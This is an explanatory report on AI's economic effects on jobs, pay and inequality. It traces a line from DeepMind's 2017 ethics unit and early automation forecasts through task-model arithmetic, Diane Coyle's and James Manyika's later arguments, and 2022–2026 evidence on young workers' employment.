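# The economic effects of AI on work, equality and inclusion: DeepMind's 2017 research theme and what has been learned since

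## 2017: DeepMind's research theme and the automation forecasts of the time

The economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are the changes it brings to jobs, pay, productivity and the division of income between workers and the owners of machines. Their study is a branch of the economics of automation, which dates back to the first factories. When Britain industrialised, James Stuart and David Ricardo expected machinery to do good on the whole, even if it eliminated jobs at first. William Mildmay understood why manufacturers had to adopt it to compete, but doubted that society would gain. *The impact of artificial intelligence on work* (2018), a research review by the Royal Society and British Academy, the UK's national academies for the sciences and the humanities, includes both views. The debate returned in the 2010s with machine learning, in which software learns a skill from data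 instead of following rules that a programmer has written.

DeepMind, a London AI company that has belonged to Google since 2014, took up the question on 3 October 2017, when it launched a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society. Verity Harding, a former policy manager at Google, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, led the unit. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that it aimed to help people who build AI act on ethical principles and to help society foresee and steer the technology's effects. Temperton (2017) reported in the WIRED UK article *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that the unit had about eight staff and six unpaid outside fellows, and planned to grow to 25 staff within a year.

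The launch post does not list the unit's research themes, so they are known from press accounts. Temperton lists six: the economic impacts of AI; privacy, fairness and openness about how systems work; who governs AI and answers for it; the control of its risks; morality and values; and the use of AI on the world's problems. TechSmart (2017), a South African technology magazine, printed a longer wording of the economic theme two days after the launch: "The economic impact of AI and ensuring inclusion and equality". On that wording, the unit had to study who would gain from AI as well as count jobs.

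Three of the six fellows worked on economic questions. Diane Coyle was a professor of economics at Manchester, Jeffrey Sachs directed a centre for sustainable development at Columbia University, and James Manyika chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The others were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and Christiana Figueres, who had led international work on climate change. Coyle told Temperton that the fellows' job was to review research, join workshops and give feedback. She had not signed any agreement limiting what she could say, and she thought DeepMind was sincere.

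Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) relayed an objection from Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, who asked how a company could pay for impartial research into a technology from which it meant to profit. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* found no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. DeepMind answered with published principles, in which it promised to place no restrictions on its research grants and never to try to influence the results, though it reserved the right to keep the size of some grants private. The conflict of interest is clear in the economic theme, since Google stood to sell the software that would replace some workers and assist others.

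### Why the forecasts disagreed

A year before the launch, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told a conference in San Francisco that he had seen no evidence of AI affecting the workforce, and that large-scale replacement of labour was "many decades away" (Fortune, 2016). But the best-known estimate at the time, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), put 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of computerisation "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

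Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, studied 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the abilities and tasks each occupation requires. A task is a unit of work within a job, such as posting entries or chasing invoices in bookkeeping. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt confident about. An occupation got a 1 if the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They then took nine O\*NET scores for abilities that engineers still found hard to build into machines. These covered perception and handling (such as finger dexterity), creativity (such as originality) and social skill (such as negotiation). They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to predict automatability from these scores, and used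 it to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations above 0.7 made up the 47% of employment, while another 19% fell in the middle band and 33% fell below 0.3.

To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half. It scored just under 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That is good, but it shows only that the labels followed consistently from the nine scores. Nobody could check whether the labels were right until the machines existed.

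Frey and Osborne rated most transport, office and factory work at high risk of automation, along with cashiers and telemarketers. They rated paralegals at high risk but lawyers at low risk. Pay and education levels fell as the risk rose, so the worst-paid workers seemed most threatened. They thought creative and social work would be safe for a decade or two. The ranking rests on what engineers found hard to automate in 2013, before software could write an essay or draw a picture on request.

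The best-known challenge was *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016), which estimated that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 OECD countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Arntz and colleagues argued against rating whole occupations, because a high-risk occupation often still contains many tasks that are hard to automate, and two people with the same job title may spend their days differently. They looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, so a bookkeeper who mostly advises clients counts as safer than one who mostly types in figures.

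Part of the gap between the 47% and 9% estimates comes from counting only jobs above a cut-off. If truck drivers have an average automation probability of 75%, rating the occupation as a whole puts every driver above a 70% cut-off. If the drivers are instead rated individually, and their scores are spread evenly between 60% and 90%, a third of them fall below the cut-off even though the average is still 75%. A 2018 study for the OECD by Nedelkoska and Quintini put only 14% of jobs above 70%, but Osborne and Frey (2018) pointed out in *Automation and the future of work* that the median job in the study had a 48% probability of automation. A count of "high risk" jobs leaves out the large part of the workforce in the middle of the range.

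Osborne and Frey also objected that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, age, education and income as inputs. This implied, they wrote, that a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The objection is fair. Pay and schooling may indicate that a worker has harder duties than others with the same job title, but sex and age hardly can. Osborne and Frey also doubted that truck drivers' work varies much, and argued that firms simplify jobs to suit new machines anyway, as farms with different soils all adopted the tractor. This argument is less settled, because they faulted the OECD for publishing no data on how drivers' tasks vary but offered none themselves.

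The three studies' shared source of data may matter more than their differences. According to Osborne and Frey, the two later studies had no information on automatability other than the 70 labels Osborne and Frey had assigned by hand. The 47%, 9% and 14% estimates therefore all extrapolate from the same expert judgements to a workforce, and they cannot confirm one another.

The McKinsey Global Institute, under Manyika, published *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* in December 2017, two months after he became a DeepMind fellow. McKinsey advises companies on automation, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Its study covered 46 countries and, unlike the others, also modelled forces that create jobs, such as rising incomes, demand for health care and infrastructure building. According to the Royal Society and British Academy, the institute found that machines could technically do about half of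 all work activities worldwide. It expected them to displace much less by 2030, from almost nothing in some countries to 30% of work in others, with 9% in India and 24% in Germany. India's lower wages probably explain much of that gap, because they weaken the case for buying a machine. The institute thought that job growth in a dynamic economy could more than make up the loss.

In 2018 the Royal Society and British Academy reported an emerging consensus that 10% to 30% of UK jobs were highly automatable. The support for this consensus was thin, since they cited only two sources for the range, the Mannheim study, which estimated 10%, and a report by the accountancy firm PwC, which estimated 30%. The academies acknowledged that such evidence was weak. Much of it was based on a few exercises in gathering expert opinion, and they suggested that the numbers might be most useful for starting a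 discussion about which kinds of jobs were at risk.

All of these figures are now dated, and even at the time most of them measured what economists now call exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, rather than forecasting unemployment. Frey and Osborne had written, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and five years later they insisted that their study "wasn't even a prediction". It left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and the chance that a machine takes over part of a job and frees the worker for the rest. To show that exposure need not lead to joblessness, they pointed out that farming employed over 40% of the US workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now.

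### From exposed tasks to pay: the task model

It takes several steps to get from a list of exposed tasks to a change in anyone's pay, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model for working through them in order. In the model, which they applied to AI in a 2018 working paper, the economy produces its output by completing a range of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Technology can change which tasks each group does, and it can add new tasks.

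One identity holds the model together:

wage bill = labour share × output

The wage bill is the total that employers pay workers. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software). The wage bill therefore equals national income multiplied by the labour share. Automation affects both, usually in opposite directions.

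In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks that people did, so employers need less labour for a given output and the labour share falls. The productivity effect works against this. Firms automate because it is cheaper, and lower costs bring lower prices, so customers buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else. Either way, output rises, and so does demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over. The Royal Society and British Academy cite American textiles up to the 1930s and steel up to the 1950s as industries where this happened. They also list a capital accumulation effect, in which firms install more machines, reducing costs further and strengthening the productivity effect. In the reinstatement effect, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and the labour share partly recovers.

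In a hypothetical economy with 100 tasks of equal weight, each task accounts for one hundredth of total income, whoever or whatever performs it. If people do 60 of the tasks, the labour share is 60%, and the wage bill is 60 when output is 100. If AI then takes over 6 of those 60 tasks, the labour share drops to 54%.

| Case | Labour share | Output | Wage bill | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
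| Before AI | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| AI takes over 6 tasks, output unchanged | 54% | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| The same, output up 5% | 54% | 105 | 56.7 | 48.3 |
| The same, output up 11.1% | 54% | 111.1 | 60 | 51.1 |
| 3 new human tasks replace automated ones, output up 5% | 57% | 105 | 59.85 | 45.15 |

With the labour share down from 60% to 54%, output has to grow by 60/54 − 1, or 11.1%, to keep the wage bill level. If output grows by only 5%, workers as a group earn 5.5% less than before. If three new human tasks replace automated ones, the labour share recovers to 57%, and the same 5% growth leaves the wage bill only 0.25% below its original level.

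The right-hand column is relevant to the equality half of DeepMind's theme. In the last case, workers lose almost nothing, while the owners of capital gain nearly 13%, slightly more than all of the growth. A country could therefore become more unequal without a fall in total pay, unless workers owned a good part of the capital.

The example also shows why a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. If the AI is barely cheaper than the people it replaces, workers still lose the 6 tasks, but output hardly rises. The Royal Society and British Academy likewise conclude from the model that the most disruptive technologies may do the most for work in the long run.

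None of this is a forecast, since the model does not fix the size of any of its effects. The exposure studies of 2013 to 2018 could inform only one of these effects, displacement, and only by giving an upper limit on the number of tasks that might be automated. Of these studies, only McKinsey's and PwC's tried to estimate how much output would rise, and new tasks are even harder to foresee. PwC estimated that about 6% of UK jobs in 2013 were of kinds that had not existed in 1990. That pace is slow compared with how quickly a company can install software, though the figure leaves out new tasks within existing job titles.

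The timing is also uncertain, and in the past the gains have been slow to arrive. The Royal Society and British Academy cite an estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without James Watt's improved steam engine of 1769, so a great invention can take more than thirty years to raise output noticeably. Wages can lag further. During the early Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while the purchasing power of wages stood still, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. Pay caught up with productivity only towards the middle of the nineteenth century. In the model's terms, displacement came early, and the effects that offset it came too late for many who had lost their work.

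The wage bill also combines all workers' pay, so it can hold steady while some workers lose badly. Call centres took on staff as typing pools shrank, but the typists may not have got the new jobs or lived near them. PwC's figures for the UK suggested that the losses might fall more heavily on people with less schooling. It put the risk of automation as high as 46% for people whose schooling ended with the exams taken at 16, and at about 12% for graduates.

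## 2018 to 2026: what Diane Coyle and James Manyika went on to argue

DeepMind Ethics & Society went on to support public debate and academic research. According to DeepMind's undated web page *Safety and Ethics*, the Royal Society and the RSA, a British social reform society, were among its partners and held public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence and then give a verdict on a policy question. DeepMind also gave unrestricted grants to several universities.

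It is unclear whether the unit ever published anything on its economic theme. *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* reported that DeepMind had promised to put all of the unit's research online, but the later web page mentions no study of jobs, pay or inequality. Two of the outside fellows, Diane Coyle and James Manyika, kept writing on the subject, Coyle at a university and Manyika at Google.

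### Coyle on what the statistics leave out

Coyle, now a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues that governments are making decisions about AI with statistics that cannot show its effects. The rules for measuring GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces) date from the 1940s. In her book *The Measure of Progress* (2025), she argued that they no longer suit an economy of software, digital services and global supply chains, according to her Technology Policy Institute interview, *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum*. In *Measuring AI* (2024), she put the "hard to measure" part of advanced economies at about four fifths.

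Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up what buyers pay for finished goods and services. They leave out what firms buy from one another to use up in production, to avoid counting it twice. They then divide the total by a price index to remove inflation, and by hours worked to get labour productivity. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) explain how these calculations can fail to capture AI's effects.

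Measured spending excludes free services. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription, so more than nine in ten users added nothing directly to measured spending.

Changes in quality complicate the next step. If a product improves while its price stays the same, buyers are getting more for their money, and statisticians should record a rise in output. They can do this fairly well for cars, whose features are visible and change slowly. AI services change quickly and in ways that are hard to observe, so statisticians may record no change when a service improves at the same price.

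AI used inside firms is even harder to measure. Official surveys usually ask whether a firm uses AI, but not how much or what for, and they group AI services with other software. Vendors also sometimes add AI, unannounced, to products a firm already has, such as Microsoft 365. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the spread of the steam engine, when tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the arrival of the factory.

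GDP and productivity can stay the same even when people receive more. Suppose that lawyers check contracts for 100 clients a year, charging £200 and taking two hours for each. They add £20,000 to GDP in 200 hours, or £100 an hour. Then 40 of the clients switch to a free chatbot that does the job equally well. Measured output falls to £12,000 and hours fall to 120, so productivity is still £100 an hour, even though all 100 people have a checked contract. The 40 clients spend the £8,000 they saved on other services, which the lawyers provide in their 80 spare hours. GDP returns to £20,000 and productivity remains £100 an hour, although people now have £8,000 worth of other services in addition to the 100 checked contracts.

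In *Why is it so hard to measure AI's effects on productivity?*, Coyle (2025) argued that most productivity gains in history came from doing things faster. Her preferred remedy is therefore for economists to track how long tasks take and who does them. In her example, the time lawyers spend checking each contract falls from 2 hours to 1.2. But Coyle and Poquiz acknowledge that time-use surveys are infrequent and coarse.

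The gap also affects the study of work. If a newspaper has AI draft its routine articles and keeps a smaller staff to check and edit them, the job statistics will show fewer journalists, but not that those who remain do different work. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want labour surveys to include questions about tasks. They also advise watching the labour share, which automation can lower even when a firm's output looks much the same.

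Carol Corrado, an economist who studies software and other intangible assets, thinks the existing accounts can do more than this implies. In *Review of "Making AI Count"* (2025), she agreed that official statistics change too slowly, but argued that AI is largely software and that the accounts already include investment in software. With three co-authors, she had found that making and using software accounted for about half of the growth in US labour productivity outside farming from 2017 to 2024. She added that savings from AI will show up in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital.

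Corrado is persuasive about AI inside firms. If an airline uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel, its accounts will show the lower costs, whatever the cause. Her estimate covers all software, though, so it cannot isolate AI's share. Total factor productivity doesn't help measure the value of the free chatbot either, because statisticians calculate it from the same measured output.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could raise growth to 30% a year, makes a broader objection. It concludes that GDP figures would be unlikely to miss growth on that scale, because past estimates have shown little bias. Part of the evidence comes from comparing early GDP estimates with later revisions, which cannot reveal something missing from both. The point about scale is still reasonable, because the gaps Coyle describes could hide a modest gain much more easily than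 an explosive one.

Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) described a consensus among policymakers and scholars that better data is needed. Until that data exists, a flat productivity figure is weak evidence that AI has no economic effect, and no evidence that AI is causing a boom that the figures miss.

### Data, market power and public services

Coyle's interest in market power goes back to *Cogs and Monsters* (2021). According to the Technology Policy Institute, she argued there that economists had to take increasing returns and network effects into account. With increasing returns, a firm's average costs fall as it grows, so the biggest producer can undercut the rest. With network effects, a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Both give large firms a growing advantage over small ones.

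Data may have a similar effect. Economists usually assume that each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before, but Coyle (2026), in *Is Generative AI coming for intangibles*, asked whether some data might bring increasing returns. If so, a company that already holds a lot of data may gain the most from acquiring more. The answer probably depends on the type of data.

Statisticians have only begun to count data. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, recommends treating data as an asset and valuing it at what it cost to produce. Coyle and Poquiz think cost is a far from perfect measure, because training data becomes more valuable as the models that use it improve. Corrado thinks this problem matters little for national totals, which combine data of many ages and uses.

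Private technology companies have much of the best evidence on how AI changes people's use of time. Coyle and Poquiz want them to share it with national statistical agencies, with privacy safeguards. Otherwise the public will depend on whatever the companies choose to release.

The measurement problem could distort decisions about spending on public services. Statisticians often value a service at what it costs to run, so if a benefits office uses AI to settle claims faster with fewer staff, its measured output may fall. Coyle and Poquiz would judge services by their outcomes instead. That is sensible in principle, but outcomes have many causes. For example, patients may recover sooner because AI improved their diagnosis or because the winter was mild.

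### Which British firms use AI

Coyle and her colleagues have also studied diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else. In *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) used official surveys to compare firms by size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. Among firms with fewer than 50, it reached only 26%. In 2023, firms that used AI were no more productive than those that did not, so any benefits had either not arrived or were too small to detect.

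How a firm is run seems to matter more. The surveys score management from 0 to 1 on practices such as setting targets, reviewing performance and promoting on merit. Coyle, Poquiz and colleagues (2026), in *More than just Plug and Play*, found that a firm's score in 2020 predicted whether it used AI or cloud computing in 2023, but not whether it used the other technologies they examined. The link to AI held after they allowed for the firm's use of other technologies. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*, concluded that the government should help firms improve their management rather than concentrate on the technology.

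This advice goes further than the evidence. Good managers may adopt AI early, but teaching management would not necessarily spread AI, because something else, such as an ambitious owner, could explain both the good management and the early adoption. Only 27% of the companies sampled answered the 2023 management survey, which also left out firms with fewer than ten employees. Later figures do fit the idea that a business can have AI without using it well. The Next Web (2026) reported that the average British business with AI was using only 1.6 kinds of it by June 2026, up from 1.4.

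### Manyika's argument from history

By January 2024 Manyika had moved from the McKinsey Global Institute to Google, where he and five colleagues wrote *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI's economic benefits. They argue that technology usually replaces tasks and seldom whole occupations. Of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation eliminated only one, the lift operator. New work also appears, and about 60% of American workers are now in occupations that did not exist eighty years ago.

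The paper reuses some figures from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, Manyika's 2017 McKinsey report. Personal computers eliminated 3.5 million US jobs, including those of typists and secretaries, but created at least 19 million between 1970 and 2015. Cars displaced over half a million jobs between 1910 and 1950 and created an estimated 7.5 million. Many of the people who built or repaired cars would have found other work if cars had not existed, so the totals cannot show that cars raised employment overall.

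Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers grew for about four decades. It later fell because customers moved to online banking and used less cash. One technology can therefore increase the number of jobs in an occupation for a long time before another reduces it.

Ben-Ishai and colleagues argue that the gains depend on four conditions: firms must invest in research and reorganise their work, people everywhere need good digital infrastructure, workers need help to adapt, and AI has to spread well beyond the leading firms. They illustrate the first with factories built around a single source of power, such as a water mill, which gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged the machines. Digital infrastructure is far behind in poor countries, where one person in four used the internet in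 2022, compared with more than 90% in rich ones.

The fourth condition draws on Manyika's work with Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics. They worried about slow productivity growth, which in the US fell from 1.7% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.5% in the decade before the pandemic. They also distinguished between two ways of raising productivity. If 100 workers make 100 units, productivity rises by 20% when they make 120 units, but also when 83 workers make 100 units. Manyika and Spence favour the first kind, in which output grows faster than firms cut labour, because it can increase employment and pay. For the whole economy to benefit, large sectors such as health care and construction have to take part. Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* also lists Manyika's essay "A 2050 thought experiment on how to get AI right", which takes a longer view of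 the same problem.

The argument's main weakness is that it relies on the past. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as they appear, the reinstatement effect will be weak, and a century of good outcomes is a poor guide. Ben-Ishai and colleagues concede that the future may differ and that change may come faster. Their example of driving is already out of date. In early 2024 they wrote that AI often took over navigation but rarely all of driving. By late 2025, Coyle and Poquiz were citing driverless taxis as a case of income moving from drivers to the owners of the technology. Google DeepMind's own *Economic Policy for AGI* raises the possibility of "profound, structural displacement of human labour".

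### Where they agree and differ

Coyle and Manyika largely agree on diffusion. Both expect little from AI until firms reorganise around it, and the British surveys partly support the concern about small firms in the Google paper.

Coyle's group emphasises managers' skill in running a firm, while Ben-Ishai and colleagues emphasise training workers through apprenticeships and career certificates. The Google paper also gives a good reason for caution about retraining. American programmes for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade often required them to give up income while they studied, and the evidence suggests that these programmes often failed to raise their pay in the long run.

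They differ more sharply on competition. Ben-Ishai and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which users' feedback improves an AI service and so attracts more users. This is the kind of network effect Coyle wanted economists to take seriously, and a newcomer with few users may be unable to match it. The Google paper says that AI must not be reserved for a few. It proposes wider access to computing power and a responsible approach to open models, but no action under competition law, which could constrain Google.

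Coyle and Manyika both want governments to take an active role. In a co-written post, *Can digital innovation, including AI, improve productivity growth?*, Coyle argued that AI's benefits depend partly on complementary government investment. Ben-Ishai and colleagues, including Manyika, want governments to support infrastructure, research and training, often in partnership with companies. They also observe that Europe and the US use similar technology but have very different levels of inequality, which suggests that public policy strongly influences who gains. However, their agenda does not include a plan to tax or redistribute the gains.

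### Both advisers' ties to Google

Coyle now also has a formal role at Google, which describes her, Spence and the economist Mohamed El-Erian as independent academic advisers to its AI & Economy Research Program. The programme publishes the kind of data Coyle has asked companies to share. Its first ATLAS dataset covers 15 million anonymised exchanges with Google's AI, across 800 occupations. This still falls short of the standing arrangement with statistical agencies that she and Poquiz proposed, because Google decides what to collect and release.

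Coyle's 2017 statement that no agreement limited what she could say was about her DeepMind fellowship, so it cannot cover the advisory role she took on later. Google's description of the advisory programme leaves out the advisers' terms and whether they are paid. *Making AI Count* was funded by public research money and carries a notice that at least one of its authors has disclosed other relationships that may be relevant. It calls for technology companies to hand over data, which seems unlikely to be a favour to Google. Still, readers could judge Coyle's independence better if Google published the advisers' terms.

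Manyika is a senior vice president of Google. On 16 September 2026 he helped to launch the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on the social effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people can do. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that Shane Legg leads it as managing editor, alongside Manyika and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chair. The three wrote in their introduction that contributors "will not always agree", and the institute says that its essays are not Google's official view. One of the first essays is on economic policy. Nine years after DeepMind made the economy a research theme, the company again has a body that publishes on the subject, and Manyika, a former outside fellow, helps to lead it.

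## 2022 to 2026: what the data show about AI, jobs and hiring

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been able to look for AI's effects in employment records instead of relying on experts' guesses about what machines might do. Most economists rank occupations by their exposure to AI and compare trends in the more and less exposed ones, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. They use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened to the more exposed ones without AI. If the two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT and the more exposed group then fell behind, AI is a possible cause.

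This method measures a relative decline, not the number of jobs lost. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people in 2022. By 2026 the exposed one still employs 100, but the other has grown to 125. The exposed occupation is now 20% below where it would be if it had kept pace, although it has lost no jobs. Or suppose five people who would have become copywriters become nurses instead, leaving 95 copywriters and 105 nurses. The gap is almost 10%, but total employment is still 200.

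### Young workers in US payroll records

Much of the debate started with a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, released in August 2025. In the latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people in the US. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups, using ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

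The sample shows no widespread job loss. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap.

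Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13% and then 16%, but those figures were adjusted for what was happening at each firm. On the simpler measure that the authors now prefer, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in about a year. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates now depend more on modelling choices. This is a weakness because the adjustment is meant to check whether exposed jobs happen to be in firms that are doing badly.

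The gap comes from weaker hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. For example, a firm with 100 junior analysts, 30 of whom leave each year, stays the same size if it hires 30 more. If it hires only 20, it has 90 analysts a year later without laying anyone off, and the people who lose out are the applicants it would otherwise have hired.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment is that it fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in those where they mostly use AI as an aid. This comparison relies on data from Anthropic about whether users of its AI model, Claude, hand tasks over to it or work on them with it. It is hard to see why a general slowdown would reduce young workers' employment only in the first group of occupations.

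Other evidence in the study weakens the case. The table shows the estimated employment gap for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
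| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the range then includes zero. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so the adjustment correctly removes any harm to graduates from causes other than AI. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. These data cannot show how much of the reduction comes from each.

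### Start dates and interest rates

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that analysis of AI's effect on jobs should start before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupational group. The risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed work such as computing than in less exposed work such as construction. That advantage began to shrink early in 2022, and in some later quarters it vanished. The risk in exposed occupations then levelled off, whereas a growing effect from AI should have pushed it up further.

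The US Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect after the launch, but that effect almost disappeared when they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates.

Unemployment claims are a poor measure of hiring, though, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim. To cover new graduates, the team studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later went into jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the difference again appeared before ChatGPT was released. This finding challenges the Stanford study more directly, but the job records stop in December 2024, and the gap in the Stanford study kept widening after that.

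Frank, one of the paper's contributors, belongs to Microsoft's AI Economy Institute as well as to two universities. Another contributor works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data.

Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, and his colleague Zanna Iscenko also question the Stanford study in *Looking for the Ladder*. They disclose their positions at Google, which sells AI and would benefit from a finding that it does little harm to workers. They warn that blaming AI for young people's troubles could lead to the wrong remedies, but accept that disruption may still come. Axios covered their work in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), alongside figures showing that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5% in spring 2023 to 8.2% in December 2025. The 2023 rate was a 54-year low, so some increase was likely with or without AI.

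Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accepted that interest rates affect overall employment, but found little evidence that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their August revision, they add that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also report that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already lost the relative advantage they gained during the pandemic, so the later fall took them below their pre-pandemic position.

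Interest rates therefore look like a good explanation for the rise in unemployment claims in 2022, but a weaker one for a hiring gap that was still growing in 2026. Choosing a better start date would not settle the question. Frank and colleagues point out that AI improved steadily before and after ChatGPT, and that employers may hire based on what they expect AI to do next.

### Graduates, Danish workers and the whole workforce

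In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, compared with the same months of the previous four years. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. If AI were shutting graduates out of work, that summer would have been a likely time to see it, because more firms were using AI and a new class was looking for jobs. The data came from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Official unemployment figures count only people who have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu also added those who wanted a job but were not searching. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

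However, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. AI could therefore make graduates' first jobs worse without adding much to the unemployment rate.

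Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But the study found no effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects above 2%. Workers did take on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, which is an early sign of the reinstatement effect in the task model. The study is strong evidence about people who already had jobs in 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence about applicants who weren't hired or about later AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own.

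The Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole US workforce. Its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should be shrinking as a share of employment. They found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no link between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

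The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in jobs among that 57% comes to roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would barely show in figures for the whole workforce.

ADP's records are detailed enough to separate young programmers from older ones, but the Stanford sample includes few firms with under ten employees and overrepresents exposed occupations. National surveys represent the country better and show a smaller gap, but they include too few young workers in each occupation to measure it precisely.

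Exposure measures also differ. The Stanford team used existing ratings for more than 600 detailed occupations, while Frank and colleagues had to average ratings across 22 broad groups to analyze unemployment claims. A broad group can combine jobs AI does well with jobs it hardly affects, so an effect on a few of them may disappear in the average. Data on actual use of Claude require no guesses about what AI could do, but they cover only one company's customers.

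### The US job market in late 2026

American employers are laying off very few people and hiring few. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that employers laid off 1% of their workers in October 2026, close to a record low, and hired the equivalent of 3.4% of employment. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest level on record.

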